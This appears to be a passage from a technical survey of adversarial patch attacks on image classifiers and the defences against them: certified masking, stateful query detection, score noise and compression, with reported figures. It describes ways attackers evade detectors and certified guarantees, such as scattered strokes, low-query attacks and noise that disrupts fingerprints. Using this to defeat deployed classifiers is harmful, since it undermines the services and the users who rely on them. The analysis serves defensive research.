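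CertMask's theorems prove that enough masks hide the patch, but not that the voting rule then picks the right label. Suppose six of 20 masks hide the patch and give the correct label, "leopard". If the attacker's patch produces "sandwich" under 13 of the others and leaves "leopard" under one, "leopard" appears seven times instead of six, and the majority rule returns "sandwich". A proof has to rule out such a patch, even if it may be hard to make. Xiang and colleagues introduced the second round because it is hard to pick out one correct answer among answers that an attacker may control.

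The 75.5% may therefore measure an easier property. It is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues obtained with Minority Reports, a masking defence that is guaranteed only to raise an alarm. An attacker can stop that defence from giving any label, which may be as harmful as a wrong label if no human is available to take over. The claimed saving in computation is also doubtful, because Lyu and colleagues' formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for their 2% patch setting. PatchCleanser's lower figures are safer to rely on until someone proves the voting rule.

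How much a defence can certify depends on how accurately the network classifies masked pictures. PatchCleanser's designers fine-tuned their networks on pictures with random squares blanked out (Cutout). *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that PatchCleanser, using an ordinary ResNet-50 without such training, certified only 4.8% of traffic-sign pictures against a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. Training on masked pictures raised this to 60.0% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.4 points.

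The same training helped against real patches. Under attack, the undefended ResNet-50 had 76.6% accuracy. Adding PatchCleanser without the new training lowered this slightly to 74.6%, while adding it with the training raised accuracy to 85.7%. The patches were made for the undefended network, so an attacker who adapted to the defence might reduce accuracy further, though not on the certified pictures.

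### The one-patch assumption

These proofs cover a single textured square if it is no larger than the defender expected. PatchCleanser still certifies 46.1% of ImageNet pictures against a 64 by 64 patch, about twice the area of the 4% squares in PatchAttack. But PatchAttack usually needs two or more squares for a targeted attack, and it can put them far apart.

Xiang and colleagues extended the proof to several patches. For K patches, the proof holds if some combination of K masks hides them all and the network gives the correct label under every combination of up to 2K masks. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, the defence certified 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one 2% patch. With 36 masks, defending against two patches instead of one raises the number of masked versions to check from 666 to about 67,000 per picture.

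A useful guarantee would not be achievable against the eight squares that PatchAttack allows in its untargeted setting. The proof would require the correct label under any 16 masks, and 16 of the 64-pixel masks can hide about 96% of the picture. Faster computers won't remove this geometric limit.

A mark's shape is less of a problem than its spread, because a mask that hides a 32-pixel square also hides any mark inside that square, however irregular. Long, thin patches need different masks. Xiang and colleagues used masks for six shapes to cover every rectangle with an area of up to 1% of the picture, from 22 by 22 pixels to a line right across it. Certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for a square to 49.8% for all these rectangles.

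One of STROKE's lines, 24 pixels long and two wide, therefore fits within the usual guarantee, but about 20 lines scattered over the picture do not. They also touch far more of PatchGuard's features than a square of the same total area. A horizontal stroke of this size can touch up to 15 of BagNet-17's 676 features, so 21 separate strokes could touch 315, compared with 36 for a 32-pixel square. A texture spread over the whole picture can touch every feature.

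Gupta and colleagues tested their untargeted strokes on BagNet-17 with PatchGuard, at a nominal area of 2%. The attack succeeded on 55.2% of images and averaged 4,817 queries, including failures, compared with 98.4% and 796 on an undefended ResNet-50. Successful attacks on the defended model averaged about 610 queries. PatchGuard seems to have protected some images for the full query budget while leaving the rest about as easy to attack as before.

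This result doesn't contradict PatchGuard's proof, because the strokes don't meet its assumption of a single patch. It shows that the defence also helps against changes the proof doesn't cover, though a test of a BagNet without PatchGuard would be needed to separate the effect of masking from that of the network. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues tested PatchCleanser. Researchers including He and colleagues have studied patches spread over separate regions against masking defences, so the one-patch assumption also matters in practice.

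### Detecting a run of similar queries

A defender can also use stateful detection, which looks for the attacker's repeated queries instead of the patch. Someone attacking a leopard picture sends the service hundreds of slightly different versions of it, which few honest users would do. Stateful detection makes no assumption about how the attacker changes the image.

Blacklight, a detector from 2022, rounds the pixel values and turns short stretches of them into fingerprints. It flags a picture that shares too many fingerprints with earlier ones. Lee and colleagues point out that this also catches honest sequences, such as frames from a security camera. Their own detector, published in 2026, adds a second check. Once it has found at least 15 similar queries, it takes the network's scores for the label of the first picture and tests whether they are correlated over time:

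Q = n(n + 2) Σ_k ρ_k² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of queries and ρ_k is the correlation between scores k queries apart. In an attack, each query builds on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift and Q is large. The detector uses the service's internal scores, so it works even if users see only a label.

For each of five black-box attacks, Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries from 20 attack sequences among 7,000 harmless pictures, including 2,000 camera frames. The table gives the average results on ImageNet.

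| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
| Two-stage detector | 100% | 6% |

The detector identified attacks after 45 queries on average. If it worked as quickly against STROKE, which tries 25 candidates per stroke, it would detect the attack before the attacker had chosen the second stroke. A 6% false-alarm rate would still be a serious burden, since a service with a million legitimate queries a day would wrongly flag 60,000 of them. However, ordinary traffic might cause fewer false alarms, because the test mixture contained unusually many near-identical pictures.

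All five attacks make small changes or try to keep the total change small. Patch attacks should be easier to detect by similarity between queries, because most of the picture stays exactly the same. The second check is less certain to work, because PatchAttack draws each patch at random from the agent's current probabilities, and its scores may show little pattern until the agent has learned something.

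Attacks that use few queries expose a clearer gap in the detector. The Perlin-noise attack with Bayesian optimisation needed seven queries per success on average, fewer than the 15 the detector requires. An attacker who adds one ready-made pattern to many different pictures sends no run of similar queries.

An attacker can also disguise the queries. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight with a simple alteration that disrupted its fingerprints, so their own detector uses secret random rounding. They then tested both detectors against OARS, an attack that probes a detector to learn how much noise it must add to evade detection. Against Blacklight, two versions of OARS succeeded on 7 and 11 of 20 ImageNet images. Neither succeeded against the new detector's similarity check within 50,000 queries.

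Lee and colleagues argue that evading their detector takes so much noise that it defeats the attack's purpose. This is true for an attacker who wants an invisible change. An attacker who pastes visible patches could tolerate far more noise in the trial images, provided that the classifier's scores remained useful and the final patch worked without the noise. No published test covers this case.

### Noisy scores, bare labels and compression

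A service can also make the search take more queries by adding noise to its scores. Suppose a good stroke lowers the score for "leopard" by 0.01 and the service adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The attacker can average repeated answers, but needs about 32 queries for each picture to reduce the standard error of a comparison to half the real difference. At that rate, a search of 646 queries would take more than 20,000. Repeating queries also makes the attacker easier to detect, and averaging the answers doesn't help if the service always adds the same noise to the same picture.

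Adding noise to the scores does not change the classifier, so a patch found elsewhere works as well as before. Returning only labels has the same limitation. Without scores, Patch-RS almost never reached its target, but PatchAttack with large patches usually did. Withholding scores also takes them away from honest customers, which may explain why many vision services still return them.

Routine compression can unintentionally weaken an attack. Panebianco and colleagues used four score-based attacks to make a classifier mistake cats for dogs, each changing any colour value by at most 0.1, and then saved the images as JPEGs. They counted an attack as surviving if the score for "dog" fell by less than 0.05.

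| Attack | Survived compression | Lost less than 0.3 of its score |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 26.7% |
| ECLIPSE, which blurs its changes | 18.7% | 89.3% |

Panebianco and colleagues think that coarser changes survive compression better, so lines one or two pixels wide may not survive it. Compression is also a much weaker defence if the service applies it to every query before classification, because the scores the attacker receives then already include its effects. The search therefore keeps only changes that survive compression.
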